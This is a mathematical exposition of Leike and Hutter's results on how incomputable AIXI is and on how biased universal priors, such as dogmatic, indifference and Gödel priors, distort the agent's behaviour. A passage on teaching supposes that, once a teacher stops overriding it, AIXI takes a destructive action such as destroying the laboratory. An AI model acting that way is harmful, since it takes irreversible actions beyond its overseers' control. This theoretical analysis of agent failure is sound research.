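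## How far AIXI is from computable (2015 to 2018)

No program can compute the predictor inside AIXI, but programs can get closer to some incomputable functions than to others. For example, a program can approximate Solomonoff's M with estimates that never decrease, but to approximate M's predictions it needs estimates that can rise and fall. In 2015 Leike and Hutter began to place AIXI on a standard scale of incomputability. Leike and Hutter (2017) collected and corrected the results in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, which a journal published in 2018.

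### The arithmetical hierarchy

The scale is the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies yes-or-no questions by how many nested, unlimited searches it takes to state them. The lowest level, Δ₁, contains the questions a program can always decide, such as whether another program halts within a thousand steps. (The full symbol, Δ⁰₁, has a superscript that makes no difference here.)

Whether a program ever halts belongs to Σ₁ because the question has the form "is there a number k such that the program halts at step k?" A computer can confirm the answer "yes" by finding such a k, but nothing it could find would confirm "no". Whether a program runs forever, meaning that it is still running at step k for every k, belongs to Π₁. A computer can refute the claim that a program runs forever but never confirm it.

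Whether a program prints infinitely many symbols is a harder question. A program does so if for every number n there is a step k by which it has printed n symbols. This "for every" followed by "there is" puts the question at the second level, Π₂. No finite run can settle it, because a program that is still printing may later stop for good, and a silent one may start again. Whether a program eventually stops printing for good belongs to Σ₂. Each further level adds one more alternation between "for every" and "there is". For example, whether some input makes a program print forever belongs to Σ₃.

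The questions that belong to both Σ₂ and Π₂ form the class Δ₂. These are the limit computable questions, for which a program can keep reporting its current answer, changing it only finitely often and ending on the correct one. One example is whether a first program halts and a second does not. A computer runs both and reports "no", switches to "yes" if the first program halts while the second is still running, and goes back to "no" if the second then halts. The report changes at most twice, but an observer cannot always tell whether another change is coming.

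An ordinary program can converge to the right answers only for problems in Δ₂. To do the same for every problem in Δ₃, it would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that immediately answers whether any given program halts. For Δ₄, it would need an oracle that answers the same question about programs that use a halting oracle, and so on.

The level of a numerical function on this scale is that of the question of whether its value exceeds a given fraction, so a lower semicomputable function is in Σ₁ and a limit computable one is in Δ₂. The level of a policy is that of the question of whether it takes a given action after a given history. Every policy on the scale falls into a Δ class, because if a computer can confirm which action the agent takes, it can also rule out the others, of which there are only finitely many. Leike and Hutter call a policy Σ₁-hard if one could answer any halting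 question by looking up the policy's action after a suitable history. Π₂-hard means the same for questions such as whether a program prints forever.

### A minimum requirement for an ideal agent

Leike and Hutter consider theoretical models of learning "useless if they cannot be approximated in practice", that is, by an ordinary Turing machine. They therefore require any ideal model to be at least limit computable. Programmers call a procedure that approaches such a model an anytime algorithm, because the user can stop it at any time and take its current answer.

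Limit computability is a reasonable minimum requirement, since no algorithm can converge to an ideal that fails it. It is also very weak, since even the halting problem is limit computable, and an algorithm that converges to a limit computable agent, unlike value iteration, need not come with any bound on its error.

### Why no AIXI is computable

If a program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could run it as part of an environment. Leike and Hutter use an environment μ that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle from the first deviation onward. They scale all values between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 forever has the value 1. Because μ is computable, it has a positive weight w in the mixture ξ.

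In μ, AIXI always follows its own policy and so receives no reward. By on-policy value convergence, the value it expects from this policy approaches zero. At every cycle, however, a different action would bring a reward of 1 forever if μ is the true environment. All of μ's predictions have been correct, so its weight has not fallen below w, and deviating is worth at least w. Eventually, AIXI expects less than w from its own policy although another action is worth at least w. This is impossible for an optimal policy, so no program computes AIXI.

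The proof uses only one fact about the universal machine, which is that it gives every computable environment a positive weight. The theorem therefore holds for every universal machine and for every way of breaking ties between equally good actions. It is the diagonal argument against computable predictors with rewards added. (Reflective oracles, a later device for agents that model one another, avoid the contradiction by answering some questions at random.)

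The proof doesn't exclude a good approximation. An agent that may fall short of the optimum by 0.01 can ignore an offer worth 2^(−300).

### Where computability is lost

Planning is not what makes AIXI incomputable. AIMU, the agent that knows its environment μ, can find an ε-optimal policy by searching only as far as the effective horizon, as Bellman's planner can, provided that μ never ends and that μ's probabilities and the discount are computable.

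Even a program that only approaches μ's probabilities from below is enough, and every environment in AIXI's mixture has such a program. Suppose there are two possible percepts and the estimates have reached 0.29 and 0.70. The first probability must then lie between 0.29 and 0.30, because the two probabilities add up to one. As the estimates rise, this interval shrinks, and the program can calculate its width.

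The mixture ξ lacks this property because some of its programs stop producing percepts, so its probabilities can add up to less than one. If the estimates have reached 0.29 and 0.50, the missing 0.21 may belong to programs that will still print a percept or to programs that never will, and no general method can tell them apart. The mixture over all programs therefore makes AIXI incomputable.

AIXI's optimal value in ξ is limit computable, just as M's predictions are, provided the agent uses Bellman's form of the value. In this form, the value after a history h is a fraction. Its numerator adds up the discounted future rewards, each multiplied by the probability of the whole history up to that reward, and its denominator is the probability of h multiplied by the total discount that remains. A program can approach both from below by running more environments for longer and by looking further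 ahead. Looking further ahead can only increase the numerator, because rewards are never negative. The fraction may rise or fall along the way, but it converges, which is all that limit computability requires.

### Ties between actions

Even when the value function is limit computable, an optimal policy may not be. If one action is better than another, sufficiently good estimates will eventually keep them in the right order, but if the two are exactly equal, their estimates may keep switching order forever. As in value iteration, no amount of calculation will reveal the tie. An exactly optimal policy can therefore be up to one level above the value function, which puts exact AIMU in Δ₂ and exact AIXI in Δ₃.

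Even an agent that knows its environment cannot always compute the best action, because two actions may be tied or nearly tied. Suppose the environment shows the agent the text of a program and offers two levers, each of which gives a reward with probability 1/2. If the program halts at step k and prints "1", the first lever's probability is higher by 2^(−k−1). If it prints "2", the second lever's is higher by the same amount. Both probabilities can be computed to any precision by running the program for long enough. After ten steps without halting, for example, any advantage must be smaller than 0.001. Yet no program can always choose the better lever. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own text and then prints the number of the lever it did not choose, which would make that lever the better one.

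Leike and Hutter have a stronger example in which the environment is semicomputable, like those in AIXI's mixture. A version of it uses infinitely many environments with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each environment gives the agent the number of the same program. Action β then brings a reward of 1 forever in every environment. Action α does so in the i-th environment only if the program prints at least i symbols, and otherwise brings nothing. If the program prints exactly ten symbols, β is worth 1 and α is worth 1 − 2^(−10), or about 0.999. The two are equal only if the program prints forever. An agent that breaks ties in favor of α therefore takes α exactly when the program prints forever, so its policy is Π₂-hard and not even limit computable.

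This difficulty comes entirely from the rule for breaking ties. Action β is never worse than α, so an agent that always takes β is exactly optimal, and its policy is trivial to compute. Leike and Hutter's theorem depends on how ties are broken, although they call that choice arbitrary.

An ε-optimal agent can ignore ties between actions. It approximates the value of each action until the estimates are close enough, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The tolerance for each decision has to be smaller than ε because the agent may lose a little value in every cycle. The resulting policy is at the same level of the arithmetical hierarchy as the value function, so an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable. Leike and Hutter add that ε may shrink over time at any computable rate, in which case the agent's expected reward converges to AIXI's.

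### Futures that end

These results use Bellman's recursive form of the value. Hutter's 2005 book defined AIXI with a different form, which Leike and Hutter call the iterative value. It adds up the rewards of a complete history of m cycles, multiplies the sum by the probability of all m percepts, and then lets m go to infinity. The one-line formula for AIXI has the same structure. The two forms agree for an environment that never ends.

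The iterative and recursive values differ when an environment can end. In an example from both versions of the work, action α brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Action β brings a small reward ε, and the environment then continues forever without further rewards. The recursive value counts each reward with the probability of receiving it, so α has the higher value. The iterative value multiplies α's reward by the probability that the history lasts m cycles, which is zero for every m above 1. The iterative agent therefore chooses β, even if ε is only 0.01, and gives up a certain reward of 1.

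In effect, the iterative agent assumes that it will survive forever. Leike and Hutter leave open whether an environment should have a positive probability of ending. However, the example shows that an iterative agent does not maximise expected reward in the environments its own mixture contains. They suggest that the definition arose as the natural way to turn minimax search for games into expectimax. The problem never arises in a game, because the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to one.

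The iterative value is also harder to compute. Computing further ahead may raise the estimate by adding more reward, or lower it by showing that an environment ends, which cancels rewards already counted. A reward counts only if the environment goes on forever, and whether it does is a Π₂ question. This difficulty disappears for a fixed lifetime of m cycles, because the environment only has to last until cycle m.

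One way to correct for the missing probability in Solomonoff's prior M is to leave out all programs that stop printing, which gives a variant usually written M̄. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, M̄ is not even limit computable. They build a machine that runs an ordinary universal machine in two modes, one of which swaps all 0s and 1s in the output, so a string such as 110 gets the same weight as its complement 001. They then add one short program for each number n, which prints n + 1 ones and a zero, followed by more zeros for as long as a certain search keeps succeeding. If the program prints forever, the string of n + 1 ones and a zero gets an additional weight of 2^(−n−2) in M̄, and otherwise it gets none. If M̄ were limit computable, comparing the weights of this string and its complement would answer a Π₂ question in the limit, which is impossible for suitably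 chosen searches. Solomonoff's own correction, which rescales M at each symbol, remains limit computable and predicts as well as M does.

### Which results hold for every universal machine

The last four rows of the table cover AIXI's discounted, infinite-horizon form. An empty cell means that Leike and Hutter state no bound of that kind.

| Function or policy | Level that suffices | Lower bound for every machine | Lower bound for a constructed machine |
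|---|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ | Not computable | |
| Predictions of M | Δ₂ | Neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ | |
| M̄ (no programs that stop) | Π₂ | | Not limit computable |
| AIMU, exact | Δ₂ | | |
| AIMU, ε-optimal | Δ₁ | | |
| Recursive AIXI, exact | Δ₃ | Not computable | Σ₁-hard |
| Recursive AIXI, ε-optimal | Δ₂ | | Σ₁-hard |
| Iterative AIXI, exact | Δ₄ | Not computable | Π₂-hard |
| Iterative AIXI, ε-optimal | Δ₃ | | Π₂-hard |

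In the abstract, Leike and Hutter write that AIXI is not limit computable and that finite computation therefore cannot approximate it. Their theorems support this only for the iterative agent with an infinite horizon on a specially constructed machine. On that machine, one environment gives the agent the number of a program and a choice between two actions. Action α brings a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β brings a reward of 1 for each symbol the program prints, but the environment ends if the program stops printing.

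Suppose the program prints exactly 1,000 symbols. With a discount factor of 0.9, a thousand rewards of 1 are worth almost as much as an endless stream of them, so β is clearly better, and the recursive agent takes it. The iterative agent takes α, because it counts none of the rewards from an environment that eventually ends. It takes β only if the program prints forever. If ε is small, even an ε-optimal iterative agent must make the same choice. Its policy therefore decides whether the program prints forever, which is a Π₂ question, so the policy cannot be limit computable.

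The article proves that exact recursive AIXI is in Δ₃ and that it is Σ₁-hard on some machines. Neither result rules out that it is limit computable (in Δ₂), and no other theorem in the article does. The example with α and β under *Ties between actions* does not rule this out either, because its environment is not a universal mixture. AIXI's mixture contains many other environments, which also affect the values of the two actions and would normally break the tie. If exact ties occurred after only finitely many histories, a programmer could in principle store the right choice for each of them, and exact recursive AIXI would be limit computable. Leike and Hutter list the frequency of ties as an open question for the iterative agent.

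The mismatch arose as the text was revised. In 2015 the iterative agent was the standard one, and the abstract described it correctly, apart from the restriction to constructed machines. The thesis and the journal version adopted the recursive value as the standard but kept the old sentence in the abstract.

### Corrections between 2015 and 2018

Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains an intermediate version of these results. The thesis claims "upper and corresponding lower bounds" for incomputability, while the journal abstract says that the lower bounds correspond "in most cases". The journal's wording fits the table better, because several rows leave a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

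The journal version also replaces a faulty proof. To show that the iterative value is in Π₂, both the 2015 paper and the thesis assume that a sequence of estimates converges to a number above q exactly when infinitely many of the estimates are above q. This fails for q = 1 and the sequence 1 + 1/m, which is always above 1 but converges to 1. Leike and Hutter credit Manlio Valenti with finding the problem, and their new proof considers when the limit is below q instead. They also thank Daniel Filan for pointing out a problem in the definition of the class of environments. Neither correction changes the levels in the table.

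### What an error bound would imply

If a function is limit computable, a program can produce estimates that converge to its value, but there may be no way to compute how close each estimate is. Suppose the program also produced a bound on the error, and this bound shrank towards zero. A user could then find the value to within 0.01 by running the program until the bound fell below 0.01, and could reach any other accuracy in the same way. The function would therefore be computable. So if a function is limit computable but not computable, no algorithm can produce such a bound, however fast the computer.

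This settles the question for M and its predictions on every universal machine. AIXI's values require another step, because the theorem that no AIXI is computable is about exactly optimal policies. A program that could compute the values to any tolerance could also compute an ε-optimal policy, so the remaining question is whether such a policy can be computable.

Leike and Hutter prove that on some machines it can't, even for an ε as large as 1/9. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until the agent has observed a row of ones followed by a zero. The length of the row is the number of a program. From then on, ν works as follows:

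- If the agent takes α, it receives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle.
- If it takes β and the program halts, it receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle.
- If it takes β and the program never halts, ν produces no more percepts.

A computer can approximate ν from below by running the program and, once it halts, assigning probability to the rewards after β. The new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ is still universal because it gives every environment in ξ a positive weight, and some universal machine has ξ′ as its prior.

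Before the choice, ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to all percepts, so the evidence doesn't favour either. The agent therefore gives ν four times as much weight as ξ, or 4/5 against 1/5. If the program halts, β is worth 1 in ν and α is worth 1/2, while in ξ, α can be better by at most 1. The advantage of β in the mixture is therefore at least 4/5 × 1/2 − 1/5 × 1 = 1/5. If the program doesn't halt, β is worth nothing in ν and α is still worth 1/2, so the same calculation gives α an advantage of at least 1/5. Leike and Hutter use the weights 1/2 and 1/8 without dividing by their sum, so they get an advantage of 1/8, which is also enough.

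A policy that takes the wrong action loses more than 1/9 and is not ε-optimal. For every program, an ε-optimal policy must therefore take β if the program halts and α if it doesn't. A computer that could calculate such a policy could solve the halting problem.

To make this choice, the limit computable agent runs the program and prefers α until the program halts. If that takes a trillion years, the agent's preference is wrong the whole time, and if it acts before then, its expected loss is at least a fifth of the largest possible value. Until the program halts, nothing the agent can observe distinguishes it from one that never halts.

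A variation on the proof that no AIXI is computable shows that even a more natural machine would not allow a computable ε-optimal policy. For any computable policy π that chooses between two actions, there is a computable environment that gives reward 1 in each cycle in which the agent does not do what π would do, and 0 in every other cycle. This environment has some weight w in ξ. At some points, a course of k actions may lead to rewards to which ξ assigns a probability below 0.99. If the agent takes such a course whenever one exists, the probability that ξ assigns to the whole history is multiplied by less than 0.99 each time. That probability can never fall below w, so this can happen only finitely often, and at most about 20,700 times if w is 2^(−300).

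Therefore, after some history, ξ predicts the rewards of every sequence of k actions with at least 99 percent confidence. If k covers the effective horizon, ξ then gives π a value of almost 0, while doing the opposite of π has a value of almost 1. An ε-optimal policy must be good after every history, including those it would not produce, so π is not ε-optimal for any ε much below 1. Raising the confidence toward 100 percent extends the argument to every ε below 1.

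For every universal machine, AIXI's values cannot be approximated with controlled error, and no ε-optimal policy is computable. An ε-optimal policy for the constructed machine can be used to answer every halting question, but these papers do not establish whether the same is true for all universal machines.

### Policies that are good from the start

Requiring a policy to be good after every history is a strict demand. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that a weaker requirement can be met: for every ε > 0, there is a computable policy whose value before the first percept is within ε of AIXI's.

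Rewards beyond the effective horizon together contribute less than ε to the value at the start, so only AIXI's actions up to the horizon matter. There are finitely many of these, so a table can hold them all. A program that follows the table up to the horizon and does anything at all afterwards is computable and comes within ε of AIXI's value.

The horizon was 51 cycles for the discount factor of 0.9 and the error of 0.1 used with Bellman's two states. With two possible percepts, the table needs one entry for each sequence of up to 50 percepts, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ entries. The sequences don't need to include earlier actions, because the table determines them. Each entry is a single action, and at least one way of filling in the table is correct.

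The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the table can be useless after the horizon or after a history that AIXI's actions would never produce. The value at the start also gives little weight to improbable histories, so a policy may fail badly after them.

The proof shows that a suitable table exists, but filling it in would require knowing AIXI's actions. On the constructed machine, no other method can produce such tables for every ε either. Each halting question arises on that machine with a probability that has a computable positive lower bound, so a program can choose ε small enough that a wrong answer would reduce the value at the start by more than ε. A program that produced a suitable table for every ε could therefore be used to answer every halting question.

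## How the choice of universal prior changes what AIXI does (2015)

AIXI's definition leaves the choice of universal machine open. This choice matters little for a predictor, because by the invariance theorem a change of machine raises the bound on total error by at most a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter proved that no similar guarantee holds for an agent that acts. On some universal machines, AIXI follows a poor policy for as long as that policy yields a little reward.

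The reason is that a predictor sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI may keep a false belief about an action because that belief stops it from testing the action.

Laurent Orseau had already proved that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter therefore studied easier classes, such as bandits, Markov decision processes and sequence prediction, and found that AIXI can fail in all of them if the choice of machine is unrestricted. Values in this section are scaled as in their proofs, so a reward of 1 in every cycle has value 1.

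### Giving any environment a large weight

Most of the constructions use a simple lemma about mixtures. Let ξ be a universal mixture with weights w_ν, let ρ be any lower semicomputable environment, and let q and q′ be fractions that add up to at most one, with q above zero. Then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture. To prove this, one only has to read off the new weights. An environment that had weight w_ν now has weight q × w_ν, and ρ has an additional q′. Every environment still has a positive weight, and the weights still add up to at most one. A program can approach ξ′ from below by doing so for ξ and ρ and adding the estimates. The definition of a universal mixture requires nothing more.

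With q = 0.001 and q′ = 0.999, almost all the weight goes to ρ, whatever ρ is. Some universal machine has ξ′ as its prior. It might read a short code at the start of its program, then either run ρ or pass the rest of the program to the original machine U.

Using ξ′ instead of ξ raises a predictor's total log loss by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the sequence, because ξ′ gives every string at least 0.001 times the probability that ξ gives it.

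### The indifference prior

If AIXI has a finite lifetime of m cycles, there is a universal machine U′ on which every policy is optimal. Suppose first that there are two actions, 0 and 1. Every program for U′ starts with a string s of m bits, and U′ passes the rest to U. It also passes on the agent's actions, but flips the action in cycle k if the k-th bit of s is 1.

For example, suppose AIXI has a lifetime of one cycle and, under ξ, action 1 brings a reward with probability 0.9 and action 0 with probability 0.1. On U′, half the weight belongs to programs that reverse the action, so each action brings a reward with probability 0.5.

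The same holds for m cycles. All 2ᵐ strings s have equal weight, and whatever the agent does, each of the 2ᵐ possible action sequences reaches U for exactly one s. Averaged over s, the percepts of the first m cycles therefore do not depend on the agent's actions. All policies then have the same expected reward, so the tie-breaking rule decides every action. Learning cannot help, because the percepts may reveal the bits of s that the machine has used so far but contain no information about the next one. For more than two actions, U′ can number the actions and shift them cyclically instead of reversing them.

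Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits. The machine also has to be matched to the agent's lifetime. U′ passes actions on unchanged from cycle m + 1 onward, so an agent that lived longer would again have reasons to prefer some actions to others. Solomonoff's predictor has a comparable weakness on short sequences. If the machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, the predictor's error bound allows a mistake on each of the first m symbols.

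### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior doesn't require a finite lifetime. It makes AIXI follow any computable policy π that someone cares to choose, by giving a large weight to an environment ν that punishes every departure from π. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ. From the first deviation onward, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. This environment is lower semicomputable, because ξ is and because a program can compute π and so detect a deviation. By the mixing lemma,

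ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is a universal mixture for every computable ε between 0 and 1. The two weights add up to less than one, which the definition allows.

Let h be a history in which the agent has always followed π, and suppose that the value of π in the ordinary mixture after h, written V_ξ^π(h), is greater than ε. The theorem is that π's next action is then the only optimal one in ξ′. The proof has three steps:

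1. Because ν copies ξ along π, both give h the same probability. By Bayes' rule their weights therefore keep their original ratio, with 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Nothing that happens while the agent follows π can change this.
2. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. If the agent goes on following π, it can expect the same in ν as in ξ, namely V_ξ^π(h), which is more than ε. The best policy that begins with π's action is worth at least as much.

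With ε = 0.1, the original weights are 0.5 and 0.05. The punishing environment then has a posterior weight of 1/1.1, or 0.909, while the agent follows π. Deviating therefore has a value of at most 0.091.

Suppose that the agent has to predict a sequence of bits, all of which are 1. It sees each bit after predicting it and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction was correct. Let π be the policy that repeatedly predicts 1, 0, 0, so that it gets every third bit right and earns 1/3 per cycle on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of π is between 0.30 and 0.37, depending on how soon the next correct prediction is due. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of this value becomes accurate, which puts it well above 0.1. (If the early estimates are too low, we can choose a smaller ε.) AIXI therefore keeps following π, although random guessing would earn 1/2 per cycle on average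 and always predicting 1 would earn 1.

Once AIXI has seen enough 1s, it is almost certain that the next bit will be a 1 if it follows π. It still answers 0 in two cycles out of three, because it assigns a probability of 0.909 to never receiving another reward if it answers 1 in those cycles. A single deviation from π would earn a reward of 1, which is impossible in ν, so ν would drop out and AIXI would act on the ordinary mixture from then on. AIXI never deviates because, under its prior, the possible gain is never worth the risk.

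AIXI abandons π only when it expects very little reward from it. To make AIXI abandon π by withholding rewards, someone would have to reduce π's expected value to about 0.1. With ε = 0.001, AIXI would keep even a policy that earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.002 in each cycle.

A very short horizon protects the agent in this task. If AIXI looks only one cycle ahead and π is wrong in that cycle, following π is worth almost nothing, while the forbidden answer is worth nearly 0.091. AIXI gives the forbidden answer, receives its reward and discards ν. Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Hutter had proved that AIXI with a constant horizon of one cycle succeeds at sequence prediction in general.

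A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI on any arm of a bandit, or in any loop of a Markov decision process, that has a nonzero expected reward. In the two-state example from the first section, value iteration finds that moving from A to B is better, but AIXI with ε = 0.1 and a dogmatic prior for staying would remain in A forever, because staying is worth 0.5 on the present scale, which is more than ε.

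Other Bayesian agents can fail in the same way if their class contains the punishing environments and the weights can be chosen freely. An agent avoids this failure if its mixture contains only Markov decision processes in which it can always return to every state, and if its horizon grows without limit. No environment in that class can punish the agent forever, whereas AIXI's class necessarily includes some that do.

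In all these cases AIXI maximises expected reward, as its definition requires. An agent that really faced a 91 percent risk of permanent punishment would be right not to experiment. The fault lies in the prior, which can assign that probability without any evidence and still count as universal.

### Imitating any computable policy

The theorem about the dogmatic prior applies only while π's expected value stays above ε. Leike and Hutter show without this condition that, for every computable policy π and every tolerance, there is a universal mixture for which AIXI's value at the start is within that tolerance of π's in every environment, even an uncomputable one.

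As with the lookup table in the previous section, only the actions up to the effective horizon matter. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, that horizon is 22 cycles on the scale used here. There are finitely many possible histories of this length, and after each one the ordinary mixture gives π a positive value, because the mixture always contains an environment in which rewards will follow. If ε is smaller than the smallest of these values, AIXI follows π for 22 cycles.

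The ε in this proof may have to be extremely small. Even so, for any chosen length of time, there is a universal machine on which AIXI starts by doing nothing for that long, if doing nothing is one of its actions.

With a finite lifetime of m cycles, π doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can hold all its actions over those cycles. Every policy then has a universal machine on which the policy's actions are the only optimal ones after every history it could produce.

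### The Gödel prior

Leike later found a prior that disables AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI that considers a program only if there is a proof that it never overestimates its own performance. Suppose the proofs must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. Let c be a program that lists everything Peano arithmetic can prove and halts if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, c never halts, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency.

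In cycle k, the modified machine U′ first runs c for k steps. If c has halted, U′ outputs a claimed value of 2, which is too high because no value exceeds 1. Otherwise U′ does what U would do. Peano arithmetic can prove that if c ever halts, every program claims too high a value. A proof that some program never does so would therefore yield a proof that c never halts, and no such proof exists. AIXItl thus admits no program, whatever limits its user sets on running time, program length and proof length, and so it has no action to take.

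Because c never halts, U and U′ produce the same output for every input. They define the same prior, and AIXI behaves identically on both. Only the proofs fail on U′, so no requirement on the prior's probabilities could exclude this case. A stronger formal system that proves Peano arithmetic consistent would admit programs on U′ again, but the same construction yields another machine on which that system's proofs fail.

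### How different the machines are

One way to measure the distance between two machines is to count the extra bits each needs to run the other's programs. The table gives upper bounds on these numbers for the machines in these proofs. K is measured on the original machine U, so K(U) is the length of an interpreter for U that runs on U itself. Each entry in the middle column also includes a constant.

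| Prior | Extra bits for U to run the biased machine | Extra bits for the biased machine to run U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) | 0 |

For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, the biased machine needs only 4 extra bits (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, rounded up) to run any program written for U. By the invariance theorem, these 4 bits raise the bound on a predictor's total squared error over an infinite sequence by at most 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8. In the prediction task above, the same change of machine makes AIXI miss two thirds of the available reward forever.

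### The search for a natural machine

One objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. On a machine without a special bias, each environment that punishes deviations from π has a counterpart that rewards them with 1 forever, and the programs for the two should be about equally long. Their effects on the value of deviating would then roughly cancel. The dogmatic prior prevents this by making the punishing environment vastly more probable than its counterpart.

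This is a reasonable expectation but not a theorem, and proving it would require defining "natural". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls weights based on Kolmogorov complexity the natural choice of prior. But Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine, and a designer can build a machine on which the punishing environment has a program of one or two bits.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller had already tried to find a definition that does not depend on a reference machine. He started with an ordinary machine, U_nice, and a string s of a million random bits. U_nice almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its program is a single 0. If the program starts with a 1, U_bad passes the rest to U_nice. U_bad is therefore also universal, but it gives s a probability of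 more than 1/2.

U_bad needs one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad, because the program that does so must contain s. Müller suggested that unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate, and he used this idea to define a random walk over all universal machines. After a machine reads one bit of its program, it acts as a new machine whose program is the rest of the tape. If reading a 0 and reading a 1 both lead to universal machines, the walk picks each with probability 1/2. If only one does, the walk takes that bit. The walk always goes from U_bad to U_nice, but it has almost no chance of going from U_nice to U_bad.

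If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, averaging over the machines with these shares as weights would give a universal prior that depended on nobody's choice. Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an endless series of universal machines, each imitating the next on almost all inputs. The chance of leaving the series falls so quickly from one machine to the next that the walk may never leave it. If that chance were 1/4 at the first machine, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the walk would have a 58 percent chance of staying in the series forever. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly runs slightly altered copies of itself.

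Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Output strings can be renamed in any computable way, for example by exchanging s with a string of a million 0s. Machines with renamed outputs imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals do, so comparing how easily machines imitate one another cannot show which machine has the right names. Some restricted sets of machines do have long-run shares, but so do their renamed versions. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will meet this ambiguity. His proof covers only the random walk, and he argues for the broader conclusion by analogy with physics.

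The ambiguity matters more to an agent than to a predictor because the output includes rewards. One renaming swaps rewards of 0 and 1, which turns a machine with a short program for hell into one with a short program for heaven. U_bad is hard to imitate only because s is random. A dogmatic machine for a simple policy has a short description, so even if Müller's method had worked, it might have given that machine a non-negligible weight.

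### Short compilers in both directions

In 2005 Hutter suggested that the chosen machine should have a short compiler on some agreed reference machine, so that the reference machine needs few extra bits to run the chosen machine's programs. This rules out U_bad, which has a million random bits built in. Also requiring the reference machine to have a short compiler on the chosen machine rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because its machine needs m bits to run U.

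A dogmatic prior passes both tests unless the limits are very strict. For a policy as simple as predicting 1, 0, 0 repeatedly, the middle column of the table is little more than an interpreter for U. In the other direction, the biased machine needs only 2 bits instead of 4 if ε = 0.25, and the policy's value of at least 0.30 is still above ε. A limit strict enough to exclude the dogmatic prior would probably also exclude most pairs of ordinary programming languages.

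Leike and Hutter object that the demand moves the choice to the reference machine. A limit in both directions is also symmetric, so if the dogmatic machine is close enough to U, a person who had started with the dogmatic machine as the reference would accept U on the same terms. The test measures how far apart two machines are, but it can't identify which of them is biased.

For prediction, short compilers in both directions are useful. Li and Teng apply their bound on a trained network's average error to the case where the machine changes between training and testing. If the complexities on the two machines differ by at most c bits, no environment's weight in testing is more than 4^c times its weight in training, so the bound keeps its form. The constants can still be large, because 4^c is 256 for c = 4 but about 10¹² for c = 20. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*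 argues that the exact choice of a shared reference machine matters little if the few machines used in its proofs have short programs on that machine. Both results concern predictors, and the example of the 2-bit compiler shows that a small constant does not protect an agent in the same way.

### Teaching the agent first

Another reply is that a teacher could remove the bias. For an initial period, the teacher would override AIXI's choices and make it try various actions, while AIXI updated its weights on the results. With the dogmatic prior above, a single forced deviation is enough, because the weight of ν falls from 0.909 to zero as soon as the deviation produces a percept ν did not predict.

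Solomonoff's error bound partly supports this reply, since it holds whatever actions the agent takes, including forced ones. For any fixed universal prior, AIXI's predictions about the courses of action the teacher keeps demonstrating must eventually become accurate. But the bound depends on the complexity of the true environment, so the teacher cannot calculate when to stop.

The mixing lemma also shows that a bias can survive if the teacher stops too early. An environment could behave like ξ for the first million cycles, whatever the agent does, and punish departures from π only after that. A teaching phase of a million cycles leaves this environment's weight at 0.909. This bias is barely harder to describe than the original one, because one million has a short program, and the biased machine still needs only 4 extra bits to run U. A longer phase would correct the bias, but the teacher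 could not tell from the first million cycles that it was necessary.

Some actions, such as destroying the laboratory, are also ones that no sensible teacher would demonstrate. A universal prior can give a weight of 0.909 to an environment that matches ξ except that destroying the laboratory brings a reward of 1 forever. The lessons would never provide evidence against this belief. If a single action could destroy the laboratory, AIXI would expect a value of at least 0.909 from taking it once the teacher stopped choosing its actions.

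Teaching can therefore correct false beliefs about actions that are safe to try. For dangerous actions, AIXI has to rely on its prior and on what it can infer from safer ones. The next section describes agents that explore on their own, which face the same difficulty without a teacher to choose the experiments.

### A prior over machines

The most recent proposal, in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, is to average over all universal machines, so that a biased machine would be only one among many. But this yields the same class of priors as before, so every dogmatic prior is also a hierarchical one for some choice of weights. The paper concludes that any better class of universal machines would have to forbid arbitrary weights.

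The hierarchy does add a way to learn from a collection of separate sequences, as a language model does in training. Each sequence changes the machines' weights, and every machine then starts the next sequence from its original prior. Over the whole collection, the hierarchy's log loss exceeds that of the machine that generated the sequences by at most −log₂ of that machine's initial weight. If that weight is 1/1,000, the excess is at most 10 bits in total, or an average of 0.01 bits per sequence over a thousand sequences.

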